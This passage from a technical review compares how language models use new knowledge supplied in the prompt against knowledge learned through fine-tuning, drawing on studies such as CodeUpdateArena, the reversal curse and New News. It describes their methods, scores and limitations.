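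Training on six worked tasks about unrelated updates raised v1.5's score from 7.4% to 21.1%, a statistically significant increase by Liu and colleagues' own test. That is almost exactly what the model scored with the correct docstring in its prompt. DeepSeek-Coder v1 shows the same pattern. These results contradict Liu and colleagues' conclusion that there was "little or negative gain from learning only the task format", though they are right that examples of the tested update matter much more.

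A model that uses a new argument it has never seen has probably picked up a habit of adding arguments that the library does not support. Such arguments are rare in ordinary code but common in this benchmark's solutions, so after six examples a model is more likely to write `argsort(scores, reverse=True)` on its own. The name `reverse` is easy to guess, because Python's built-in `sorted` function already uses it and GPT-4 had instructions to invent changes that suited the library. The prompt may also have helped, because it includes the task's tests, and any test that still called the new function would have shown the model the argument. Neither explanation has been checked.

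Part of the success of training on examples therefore comes from the habit rather than from knowledge of the particular update. On the 161 tasks, the update's own examples account for about 29 points (from 21.1% to 50.3%). The score for the docstring in the prompt may be low because that model lacked the habit. A fairer experiment would first give every model the habit by training it on examples of other updates, then compare the docstring in the prompt with the docstring in training.

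### What the test prompt leaves out

The appendix of *CodeUpdateArena* contains the prompt templates. A model trained on a docstring gets one worked example, followed by the scenario, the problem, the signature of the program to write and the tests. The template does not mention the update. It doesn't necessarily mention the changed function either, because GPT-4 had instructions to keep the package and the exact terms of the change out of the problem statement. The worked example probably reveals nothing about the update, since the unmodified models would otherwise have scored higher.

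To succeed, the trained model must connect a ranking of students with `numpy.argsort`, use the new argument instead of reversing a list in the familiar way, and write the call correctly. When the prompt includes the docstring, its first sentence names the function and describes the change, so the model can skip most of these steps. A human programmer who remembered every word of the release note might well reverse the list out of habit and score zero.

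Liu and colleagues conclude that training a model to repeat new knowledge does not help it use that knowledge, but they report no test of whether the trained models could recite the docstring, complete the new signature or answer a direct question about the new argument. So the result does not show that the models had stored the docstring but could not use it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the docstring did reach the weights. The model was trained for ten updates on one short text, and in the entity experiments five to ten updates were enough for a model to learn a definition almost by heart. The losses on HumanEval show that the weights changed substantially. More training did not help, since DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 scored 7.0% after two, five or ten updates. On the other hand, the LoRA add-on covered only two of the attention matrices in each layer and none of the MLPs, which several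 studies link to recalling facts. But it learned a good deal from worked examples, so it was not simply too small.

The other explanations of a gap also remain possible. The training text was a notice of a change, formatted as a user message, so its wording was very different from that of the program the test called for. The model may also have stored the change in a form it can use to answer direct questions but not to plan a program. One could tell these explanations apart by asking the trained model directly which argument makes `argsort` sort in descending order, or by naming the function in the task. Multiple-choice questions, which later researchers used for invented coding news, would also remove the need to think of the function unprompted.

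### Following documentation is a skill of its own

The prompt scores in *CodeUpdateArena* leave a lot of room for improvement. Later work shows that such scores depend on how much documentation the prompt contains and on how the model was trained to use it.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 real changes from Python library versions released after December 2023. They tested eleven models whose training text ended before then, ranging from a DeepSeek-Coder model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o mini. The models had to write a short program demonstrating each changed function. One version of the prompt contained a brief description of the change, and the other added the function's full documentation.

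Adding the documentation raised the average adoption rate, the share of programs that at least attempted to use the changed function, from 74.64% to 92.87%. Among the programs that adopted the change, the share that ran without an error rose from 42.55% to 66.36%. Multiplying the two rates gives the estimated share of all programs that both adopted the change and ran without an error, roughly 32% with the short description and 62% with the documentation.

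The researchers had no tests of what the programs computed, so a program that ran could still be wrong. They used another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge adoption, and it agreed with human annotators on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 programs. These limits affect both versions of the prompt, so they do not weaken the comparison much.

The weaker prompt in this study still includes a sentence or two about the change, much like the update notices in *CodeUpdateArena*, which describe what is new but omit examples. A model that gets little from such a notice in its prompt should not be expected to get much from training on it.

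Modifications to existing functions, such as a new parameter, were the hardest type of change. Even with full documentation, 58.19% of the programs that adopted them ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most with what a model already knows. The invented `reverse` argument is a change of this kind. The result fits the earlier finding that text overriding old knowledge competes with what is stored in the weights, though the researchers did not test the cause directly. Asking a model to reason first and then check its own program against the documentation, which was already in the prompt, raised the share of running programs by another 11 points, mostly for modified and newly added functions.

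Training can also improve how well a model follows documentation. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They took about 1,800 real changes from the release notes of nine libraries and had GPT-4 write each pair of programs, one for the old version and one for the new. The model read the old program and the text of the change, and had to produce the new program. Its reward was

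$$r = \begin{cases} 3.5\,s - 1.5 & \text{if the program is valid Python} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *s* is the similarity between its program and the reference, from 0 to 1. A separate reward covered the format of the answer. Training never ran the programs.

On *CodeUpdateArena*, with the docstring in the prompt, reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt pass rate of the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder from 67.3% to 78.7%, slightly above that of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model (78.2%). DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 rose from 59.1% to 63.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same program pairs brought Qwen only to 69.4% and lowered DeepSeek to 53.4%. Fine-tuning also did more harm to general programming ability. On a harder version of HumanEval, Qwen fell from 84.1% to 70.2% after fine-tuning and to 81.7% after the best version of reinforcement learning.

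Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to models' "laziness" about information in the prompt. In their example, the docstring describes a new option of `math.degrees` that converts gradians, a unit of angle, into degrees. Before training, the model ignored the option and wrote its own formula, which was wrong by a factor of two. After training, it called `math.degrees` with the option. This is only one example, and the overall scores don't measure how common the change was. They are ordinary pass rates, not UPass, so a correct solution counted whether or not it used the update. Some of the gain may come from better programming in general.

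Faults in the benchmark also account for some of the low scores. Wu and colleagues found tasks in which the prompt never explained what an argument meant, and others where the prompt and the tests spelled a unit's name differently. After correcting these faults and using a different prompt, they measured a first-attempt pass rate of 59.1% for DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, about eight points above the original paper's score of 50.9% with the docstring. They compared their result with 46.8%, the original score without the docstring, which makes the gain about twelve points. The original researchers had already found faulty tests in 13 of 66 tasks that GPT-4 failed.

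*ReCode* changes the weights but puts none of the tested updates into them, so the model still gets every new fact from the prompt. The training improves the model's use of such facts. If its ability to learn from training text stays the same, the gap between learning from the prompt and learning from training text widens.

### Replacing one known function with another

Model editing gives a different result, at least for a narrower task. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, studied deprecated functions, which maintainers have marked as ones programmers should stop using. For example, the deep learning library PyTorch has replaced `torch.svd` with `torch.linalg.svd`. The researchers collected functions from GitHub that call the newer version, cut each one off just before the call, and kept the cases in which a model reliably completed the line with the deprecated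 function. Their benchmark, EDAPIBench, has more than 3,000 such cases for three small code models.

They then applied ten editing methods, one case at a time, with the newer call as the target. AdaLoRA was the best at changing the model's completions. It is a variant of LoRA that gives more trainable parameters to the parts of the model that matter most for the task. The researchers also developed their own version, AdaLoRA-L. It uses the size of the training gradients to find layers that matter for every function, freezes them, and trains only layers that matter for the function being edited.

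| Model | Method | Same code | Reworded code | Different code, same function | Unrelated code, same completion as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion) | AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| | AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| CodeGemma (2 billion) | AdaLoRA | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.2 | 51.2 |
| | AdaLoRA-L | 99.2 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) | AdaLoRA | 98.3 | 93.9 | 58.0 | 55.0 |
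| | AdaLoRA-L | 98.4 | 93.0 | 75.3 | 80.0 |

The scores are percentages of completions that contained the right function name. An edit made in one piece of code usually carried over to quite different code, but less reliably than to the original. With AdaLoRA, about half of the completions for unrelated code no longer contained the function that the model had written before. Training fewer layers prevented most of this damage, but that does not prove that the model stores its knowledge of the function in those layers.

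Methods that rewrite a located MLP matrix, including ROME, almost never produced the new function, even on the code used for the edit. The code before a function call has no obvious subject, so it suits these methods as poorly as the entity definitions did.

These results look much better than those from docstring training in *CodeUpdateArena*, but the task is easier in several ways. The training text has the same form as the test, code that ends with the call, and the score in the table checks only the name. When Lin and colleagues required the whole line to match, AdaLoRA-L scored between 10.3% and 21.4% on different code. Models of this size rarely complete a whole line exactly even without editing, so editing may not be the cause of these low scores.

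Most of the functions were not new to the models. Maintainers had deprecated all the functions before the training text of Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma ended, and all but six before DeepSeek-Coder's ended. The models had probably seen both versions in training and preferred the old one. Changing a preference between two known functions is easier than teaching a new argument from its description. For DeepSeek-Coder, the six functions deprecated after its training text ended transferred slightly less well to different code, but that comparison rests on 38 cases.

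EDAPIBench doesn't test documentation in the prompt, so it doesn't measure the gap between prompting and training. The closest method it tests scans the model's output, swaps in the new name and lets the model continue from there. This method got the name right in different code in over 96% of cases, well above AdaLoRA-L's rate.

### Practice on some functions, descriptions of others

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the docstring result in *Programming by Backprop*. They trained models on instructions, mostly function source code, and then tested whether the models could carry out those instructions without seeing them in the prompt.

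In the main experiment, the functions are randomly generated sequences of arithmetic steps, so the models cannot know them in advance. For example, a function called Snurg might multiply a number by three and, if the result is above ten, subtract four. Training includes Snurg's code, and the test is a word problem that asks what Snurg returns for the input 5. The right answer is 11.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model trains on the code of 100 functions, together with 30 worked examples of running each one. In the second, it trains on only the code of 100 other functions, on which it is then tested. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, went from zero accuracy before training to 37% after both stages. With either stage alone, accuracy was negligible or low.

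The second stage alone is the closest equivalent to docstring training in *CodeUpdateArena*, and it failed in much the same way. The first stage made the difference, though it contained nothing about the tested functions. It gave the model practice in connecting a description seen in training with the behaviour it describes. Cook and colleagues found that, after this practice, one function's code taught the model about as much as up to 100 worked examples of running it. The practice took 3,000 worked examples, so the method reduces the total number needed only when there are many functions to teach.

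Reversing the order produces the best evidence about storage. The model first trains on the code of all the functions, including those in the test, but can't yet run them. It then practises on worked examples of the other functions only, and its accuracy on the tested functions rises too. Nothing in the second stage could have taught the model what those functions do, so the information must have entered the weights during the first stage and remained unusable until the practice. Accuracy on the tested functions rose faster with reinforcement learning than with ordinary fine-tuning, where the model first memorised the practice examples.

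This reversed order did no better than practice alone on programming-contest problems, where the models already knew similar programs. In a test with invented grammars, models had to write sentences that obeyed rules they had seen only in training. Both orders worked, but the reversed one worked less well.

Cook and colleagues also varied the text introducing each function's code, using a set of 20 templates, and found this variation essential, while *CodeUpdateArena* used one wording for each docstring. Code worked better than the same instructions in plain English, though the difference shrank in larger models. A test question about Snurg also points the model to the function and offers no familiar alternative. A model that ignores what it learned about Snurg gets the answer wrong, whereas a model that ignores the new argument of `argsort` can still write a correct program, though that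 program does not count as a success.

Even so, Cook and colleagues found that models ran functions more reliably with the code in the prompt than after the full training, and 37% is far from dependable. Their result shows that models can sometimes learn to act on descriptions seen only in training, but not how *CodeUpdateArena* would have come out with the same preparation. Its ablation tested part of that preparation, and practice on unrelated updates alone brought DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 to 21.1%. A fuller test would follow that practice with training on the docstring of the tested update, then measure how many more programs call `argsort` with `reverse=True`.

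## Reversed statements and syllogisms: a whole dataset in the prompt or in training

Reversing a sentence is much simpler than the programming tests, in which a model had to think of the changed function unprompted and then write working code with it. Anyone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can say who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models can do this with a sentence in the prompt but not with one they have only seen in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues extended the comparison to whole datasets and to inferences that combine several statements in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025).

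### Trained on "A is B", asked about B

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrity names and descriptions, paired them at random, and wrote sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate sentences. Each celebrity had 30 paraphrases per order, for a total of 3,600 training sentences. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these sentences and tested the models with new wordings.

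The largest model (175 billion parameters) named the celebrity from the description 96.7% of the time when it was trained with the description first, and never when it was trained with the name first. When given the name and asked for the description, it was right 50.0% of the time after name-first training and 0.1% after description-first training. After name-first training, models of four sizes also rated the correct name no more likely than a random one when given the description.

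When the sentence was in the prompt, even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, answered at least 96% of the reversed questions correctly. The prompt contained only one relevant statement and three solved examples, so this was about the easiest test of using new knowledge from a prompt.

Next-token loss explains much of the failure, which the researchers named the reversal curse. Training on the sentence about Barrington makes the description more likely after the name, but the loss doesn't reward making the name more likely after the description. In the LoRA equation, the hidden states that the name produces retrieve the new information, and a question that starts from the description produces different hidden states. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation, calling the update "myopic", but they did not test it.

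In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, the function code was in the weights but needed practice to become usable. Another experiment by Berglund and colleagues suggests that this is not true of the reversed fact. They trained Llama models on 1,100 invented instructions, such as to give a certain answer to a certain question. For 1,000 of these, the training data also contained the question followed by its answer, so the models practiced carrying out such instructions. On the other 100, the models scored above 80% if the instructions had put the question first and below 7% if they had put the answer first. Practice on 1,000 instructions therefore did not make the reversed link usable, most likely because training had never stored that link in the weights.

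Changing the training objective helps models recall reversed statements. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0% on one type of reversed question, while GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once in the normal order and once backwards with names kept intact, which also greatly improved reversed recall.

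Ordinary models seem to have the same weakness with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This is probably because texts mention the famous child first, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained.

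### The same data by both routes

Lampinen and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model from 2024. They either fine-tuned it on a dataset or put the dataset's documents in a single prompt, followed by the question. Answering from the prompt was harder here than in the earlier experiments because the model had to find the relevant sentence among hundreds of similar ones.

They scored answers by likelihood. For a question *x* and a set of candidate answers *C*, the model's choice is the candidate to which it gives the highest probability:

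$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\; \log p(y \mid x)$$

The prompt does not list the candidates. The model never has to write an answer, so bad phrasing can't lower its score. But it can be marked correct even if it gives the right candidate a low probability, as long as it gives the wrong ones even lower probabilities.

| Dataset | Training data | Test | Prompt compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
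| Celebrities | The 3,600-sentence celebrity dataset | Choose the name that fits a description, out of four | Near ceiling in the prompt, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated with ten different openings | Choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp" | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
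| Syllogisms | 69 texts with two premises each | Choose the conclusion, out of six | Prompt much better, fine-tuning above chance |
| Invented hierarchy | 2,200 documents about 110 categories | Reworded, reversed and chained facts, and categories with almost no training data | Prompt moderately better overall, with hardly any advantage on the last group |

The fine-tuned model scored near zero on the celebrities, although guessing would have scored about 25%. It always preferred names that had come after a description in training. The names in the test had only ever come at the start of their sentences, so the model passed them over whatever the description was. Part of the gap of nearly 100 points therefore comes from a learned preference for certain names.

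### One syllogism worked through

One of the syllogism texts gives two premises about three nonsense words: "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test names only yomp and troff, and the model has to choose among six statements, which combine "all", "some" or "no" with either order of the two words.

Every troff is a glon and every glon is a yomp, so the correct answer is "All troff are yomp". "Some troff are yomp" also follows if there are any troff, but only the stronger statement counts as correct. The reverse, "All yomp are troff", does not follow, because some yomp may not be troff.

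The word glon doesn't appear in the test question, so this is a two-hop question with glon as the bridge entity. A fine-tuned model has to retrieve glon from its weights.

Fine-tuning still did better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple association can solve some forms of syllogism, since a model that links troff to glon and glon to yomp may well link troff to yomp. Association fails when "some" replaces "all". For example, some birds are pets and some pets are dogs, but no birds are dogs. Most valid conclusions can't be found by association, which is probably why the model did much better with the dataset in the prompt.

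### Facts inside a larger body of knowledge

The hierarchy copies the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects but replaces the real words with nonsense ones. A dog becomes a "grud", a mammal an "abme" and warm-blooded "rony". The documents are 4 to 20 sentences long and read a little like encyclopedia articles, and the training data includes some questions with answers. The wrong answers in the tests are properties or categories that belong to something else in the hierarchy, so the model can't pick the right answer by general plausibility.

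Putting the dataset in the prompt had a slight advantage over fine-tuning on reworded facts and a larger one on reversals and syllogisms. But the fine-tuned model was better than chance on reversals, unlike on the celebrity data. Lampinen and colleagues think the surrounding facts helped it infer the answers. If the training data includes "birds include eagles" and also "eagles have wings", the second sentence makes it easier to guess that eagles are a type of bird. The model may therefore still lack the reversed link and be inferring the answer from other facts, stored in the right order. Real documents usually describe a thing from several directions, so a celebrity who appears in only one sentence is an unusually harsh test.

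For some categories, the training data stated only the parent category. The tests covered everything that follows from that fact, such as the properties a grud inherits from abmes. Fine-tuning did poorly here and putting the data in the prompt did hardly any better, so the small gap is no evidence that training stored the facts well.

The way the researchers built the prompts may also have contributed. Long prompts caused interference, so for the largest datasets they kept only a random eighth of the documents, relying on facts being repeated across documents. That would leave about 275 of the 2,200 documents, and the only fact about a category could easily have been in one they dropped. Where the prompt did better than fine-tuning, the cut makes its advantage more impressive, because the fine-tuned model had trained on every document.

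### Training on the model's own inferences

A model that can reverse a statement in its prompt but not one in its weights can do the reversing before training. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out inferences from the training data, then fine-tuned a model on the original data plus these inferences, a method they call augmentation.

They did this in two ways. In the first, the model saw one sentence at a time, with examples of how to reword and reverse statements. From "trillips are taller than zax" it should produce statements such as "zax are shorter than trillips". In the second, the prompt contained the full training set followed by one document from it, and the model had to link that document to the rest and state all the consequences it could find. Other researchers instead have the model write questions about a text.

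After augmentation, fine-tuning did about as well as the prompt on the celebrity reversals, and better on the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy tests.

A model can learn more from its own inferences than it can work out from the prompt, even though the inferences add no information. This is possible because the work is split into steps. At test time, a model with everything in its prompt must find the right sentences and draw the conclusion at once. During augmentation, the model works on one sentence or document at a time and writes its conclusions down, so after training on them it only has to recall one. The fine-tuned model also doesn't have to handle a long prompt, and training may have made the nonsense words more familiar.

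Augmentation therefore gets around the reversal curse without removing it, because it adds "Zax are shorter than trillips" to the training data in the order that the test requires. Nothing in the results suggests that the model would be any better at reversing the next fact it trains on, and the method covers only the inferences that a person or model has written out. The prompt for single sentences gave reversals as examples, so it already asked for the kind of inference that the reversal tests measure.

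Augmented fine-tuning worked better when every sentence was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that when a document states a fact in several ways, the first statement makes the later ones easy to predict, which leaves little loss for training to reduce. Splitting the documents sometimes made ordinary fine-tuning worse, so on the hierarchy they compared against ordinary fine-tuning with unsplit documents.

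A smaller experiment with procedures shows that an improvement after training need not come from better storage. The model had to learn invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, such as turning sin into "meep". With few examples, it generally did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding a remark about the type of expression to each of eight training examples improved fine-tuning, but only if the remark came before the answer. One explanation is that the fine-tuned model learned to write such a remark first and use it while answering, as in step-by-step reasoning.

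### When the text in the prompt is not enough

All of these results come from one model family, and the prompt's advantage depends on how well a model uses the text in its prompt. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, ordinary fine-tuning did better than the prompt on some of the hierarchy tests, including syllogisms. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy with the full dataset in the prompt also fell significantly, which may be why the prompt had a smaller lead on the nonsense comparisons.

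Finding one sentence and turning it around is also far easier than most uses of new information. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to measure how well models learn from a demanding text in their prompt. Experts wrote or adapted 500 texts containing knowledge that models are unlikely to have, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual of an invented drone system. They also created 1,899 tasks that depend on these texts. Without the text, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

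The scoring is strict because an answer must meet all of a task's yes-or-no criteria, which average 16.6 per task. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. The models also failed for reasons unrelated to learning. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 35.3% had formatting errors. Still, 55.3% ignored relevant parts of the text and 61.5% misapplied them (one answer can have several faults).

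Later scores are hard to compare. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports 21.1% for GPT-5.1 in a new run. Its method, which has the model first extract written skills from the text, added one to three points when one component was removed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) still used 23.7% as the reference score in July 2026. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.1 to judge the answers, and no model solved more than 7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 itself solved 3.7%. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), a sister test with material such as bank statements, GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of the tasks with the text and 1.7% without it. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures do not show what the best models can do now.

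CL-bench shows that a model can fail a task even when the prompt contains everything needed to do it. It does not include fine-tuning, so it can't show whether models use new knowledge better from the prompt or from training.

### Strings from an invented grammar

Fine-tuning has the advantage for one kind of learning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, up to 1,024 strings of symbols generated by the rules of an invented grammar. One rule, for example, turns a certain element into either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and other rules combine these pieces. The models received the strings without instructions, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

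The probability a model gives to a correct string is not a fair basis for comparison, because the prompt itself changes the probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could tell correct strings from incorrect ones, including strings with only a few symbols changed. The score is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big[\,\mathrm{loss}(s) < \mathrm{loss}(s')\,\big]$$

where *s* is a random correct string and *s′* a random incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the model always finds the correct string more predictable. They also used the best setting for each route, varying the number of training passes and the number of times the prompt repeated the examples. Some earlier studies that favoured the prompt had fine-tuned for as little as one pass.

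On new strings from the same grammar, fine-tuning did better than learning from the prompt in most models and about equally well in the rest. On strings from a different grammar, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the grammar was close to the original. Fine-tuning brought nearly all the models to a similar level, whereas learning from the prompt improved with model size and depended on which symbols the grammar used, much as nonsense names reduced Gemini's accuracy.

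The usual result probably reverses here because the training matches the test. Next-token loss directly trains the model to predict the next symbol of a string from the grammar, and many examples share the same few rules. A reversed celebrity fact appears in no training sentence, and other celebrities' facts don't help the model guess it.

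## Invented news: why training on a text can teach less than training on questions about it

The strings from the invented grammar had the same form in training and in the test. A news report, however, describes an event once, and people then ask about the event in many ways, often about things the report only implies.

In an early study, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning on articles with retrieval, a form of prepending in which a search program finds a relevant passage and puts it in the prompt. They tested models of seven billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about real events that happened after the models' training text ended. One of the models, Mistral-7B, answered about 48% of the questions correctly with no help, 50% after training on the articles, 59% after training on several paraphrases of each article, and 88% with retrieval.

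### Questions about consequences

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, invented news so that no model could have seen it in training. They wrote 75 short items, 15 in each of five domains: mathematics, coding, discoveries, record-breaking achievements and world events. Each item has five four-option questions, 375 in total. They wrote almost all of the material by hand. When they tried generating it with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, the news was often too vague to have clear consequences, and the questions often gave away the answer.

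One mathematical item announces a new operation called addiplication, defined as

$$\mathrm{addiplication}(x, y) = (x + y)\cdot y$$

The test question is then to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, with the options 7, 28, 12 and 24. The answer is (3 + 4) · 4 = 28. Two of the wrong options, 7 and 12, are the sum and the product, which someone might guess from the name. Since 28 does not appear in the news, a model can't pass by repeating words from its training text.

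In one coding item, the news is that NumPy accepts `dim` as another name for the argument `axis` from version 2.7.0. The question shows a program that calls `np.sum(numbers, dim=0)` on an array with the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, and asks for the output. The right answer is the column sums, [4, 6]. One wrong option is the error message from a version of NumPy without the new name.

This is an easier test of a changed function than *CodeUpdateArena*, because the question already contains the new argument and the model only needs to have learned that it works.

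Some questions can be answered without reading the news. For example, one item announces that the European Union has dissolved, and a question asks whether people widely expected this. Before it was trained on the news, the seven-billion-parameter model correctly answered that few people had, because that is what one would guess about such an event. Park and colleagues therefore also report the models' scores before this training.

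### The gap by domain and model size

The researchers tested six Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA with 16 pairs of trained vectors for each matrix. In ordinary fine-tuning, each training example was a short conversation in which a user asks to hear more about a topic and the assistant replies with the news. The request had five possible wordings and the reply had five possible openings, so the 1,024 training conversations about each news item included at most 25 different ones. Training on the bare text of the news instead of conversations worked even less well.

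Park and colleagues tested a model by having it write out its reasoning and then choose an option. They asked each question five times with the options in random order. Unlike Lampinen and colleagues, they decided against comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers, because these partly measure how familiar a string is to the model.

The paper's charts show that the models with three billion parameters or more did well in all five domains when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after ordinary fine-tuning. The two smallest models often failed even with the news in the prompt, so their failures after training reveal little about storage.

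The charts show the best of eleven checkpoints (saved states of the model) from each training run, including the untrained model. The researchers picked the best checkpoint by its score on the test questions, which makes fine-tuning look more effective than it was. For small models, the best checkpoint was often the untrained one.

By the end of training, accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning had almost always dropped to zero. Random guessing would give 25%, so a lack of knowledge about the news can't by itself explain a score of zero. The model has probably stopped answering multiple-choice questions properly, perhaps because every reply in its training data recited a piece of news. If so, part of the gap at that stage comes from damage to its ability to answer such questions.

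### Three kinds of self-generated text

Park and colleagues next had each model write its own training data with the news in its prompt. They call this System-2 fine-tuning and tried three versions of it, again with 1,024 conversations for each news item:

- **Paraphrases.** The model rewords the news ten times in one conversation, each time in a new style. In training, the paraphrase is the assistant's reply to a request for news about the topic.
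- **Implications.** The model writes paragraphs about what follows from the news, and these take the place of the paraphrases.
- **Question-answer pairs.** In one conversation, the model writes ten questions that test knowledge of the news. In a second, it answers each question with the news in its prompt, under instructions to reason first and to act as if it already knew the news. The training example contains only the question and the answer.

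The method is similar to the augmentation in the syllogism experiments. It is also a rough form of context distillation, because the model learns to give the same answers without the news in its prompt as it would give with it.

Question-answer pairs worked best and were the most stable during training. For the larger models, training on them raised accuracy in mathematics and coding almost to the level reached with the news in the prompt. In the 14-billion-parameter model, implications also helped considerably, but paraphrases hardly helped.

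The gap was harder to close in the other three domains, at least for the Qwen models. On discoveries and events, Llama-3.1-8B trained on question-answer pairs matched or exceeded its accuracy with the news in the prompt. The Qwen models' remaining gap in those domains therefore does not reflect a general limit on what training can achieve.

The training did little harm to other abilities. Scores on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions held steady in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, except that the larger model got slightly worse at mathematics after training on the discoveries. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on one domain and then another, it forgot relatively little of the first.

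### Why questions taught more

In one example published with the paper, an invented news item says that the version-control program Git now has a merge strategy called `ai`. After ordinary fine-tuning on the item, the 32-billion-parameter model answered a question about it by saying that `ai` is not a valid strategy name. The fine-tuning had trained the model to produce the news on request, but the question brought up its older knowledge of Git. Whether the model uses the news seems to depend on the form of the request, although the paper does not show whether the same model could still recite the item.

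Another item defines the "sumgit transform" of a function *f* as the logarithm of the sum of its first *n* values. If every value is 1, the answer is log(*n*), but a model trained on paraphrases answered *n*. It had recalled the sum but not the logarithm.

A model of the same size trained on question-answer pairs did better on a similar item, the "fs-sum", defined as *x*² + *y*. When asked for the fs-sum of 5 and 3, it wrote out the definition, substituted the numbers and chose 28.

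These are single examples, but the last one suggests a likely reason for the success in mathematics and coding. When the model writes down the definition, it puts it into its own context, where attention can read it as if a user had supplied it. The weights only have to produce the definition when a question calls for it, and the model can then use it as it would any other text. The question-answer data trains this habit because the answers contain reasoning that starts from the news. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that a remark helped their fine-tuned model only if it came before the answer.

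Some trained models also refer to "the news provided" when the prompt contains no news. They had learned to answer like a model that had the news in its prompt, including phrases like this one, which that model still sometimes used despite an instruction to hide the news.

The questions also make the training more like the test. Both consist of a question followed by reasoning and an answer, and the model's questions may cover the same consequences as the researchers' own. Park and colleagues compared the meanings of the two sets of questions and found them highly similar, though not identical. The method therefore teaches the consequences that the model's questions cover, and the experiment does not show how well a model would handle consequences unlike any in its questions.

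Some of the generated questions had no answer in the news, such as one about the average weight of a newly discovered giant bird, and the model's answer was that the news gave only its height. A few conversations were nonsense. The training still worked, probably because each news item had many other question-answer pairs.

### Better data or a better learner

Larger models gained more from training on their own question-answer pairs. This could be because they write better pairs (GPT-4o rated theirs more highly) or because they learn more from the same pairs.

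To separate the two, Park and colleagues trained each of the six models on the pairs written by each of the six, 36 combinations, and measured accuracy in mathematics and coding. Training worked when the learner and the writer were each above a certain size, and failed otherwise. A very strong learner could not fully make up for very poor data, nor could very good data fully make up for a very weak learner. A strong model trained on pairs from a weaker one could still do better than the weaker model.

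The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters still fell short when the researchers gave them as much computation as the 14-billion-parameter model had used. Among the models with at least three billion parameters, accuracy in mathematics depended mainly on the amount of computation and hardly on size. A larger model uses more computation on each training example, so the larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. Park and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

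### Whole articles instead of single sentences

The items in *New News* are one or two sentences long, whereas real news comes in articles. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, used 117 real articles from 2023 and 2024 and 468 questions about them. Their model, Llama-2-7B, whose training text ended in September 2022, wrote its answers without options to choose from. Another language model judged whether those answers agreed with the expected ones.

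Training on the articles with next-token loss helped only modestly. The researchers then added up to 40 rewritten versions of each article to the training data, using several methods. One method was plain paraphrasing. Another, called Rephrasing the Web, used instructions for four kinds of rewrite: one simple enough for a toddler, one in the style of Wikipedia, one in terse and difficult language, and one as a set of questions with answers.

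Accuracy rose steadily with the number of versions for both methods. With all four instructions, the model came within a few points of the accuracy it had when the correct article was in the prompt. Without the questions and answers, it did about as well as with plain paraphrases. Questions and answers alone did better than the three styles of rewriting combined.

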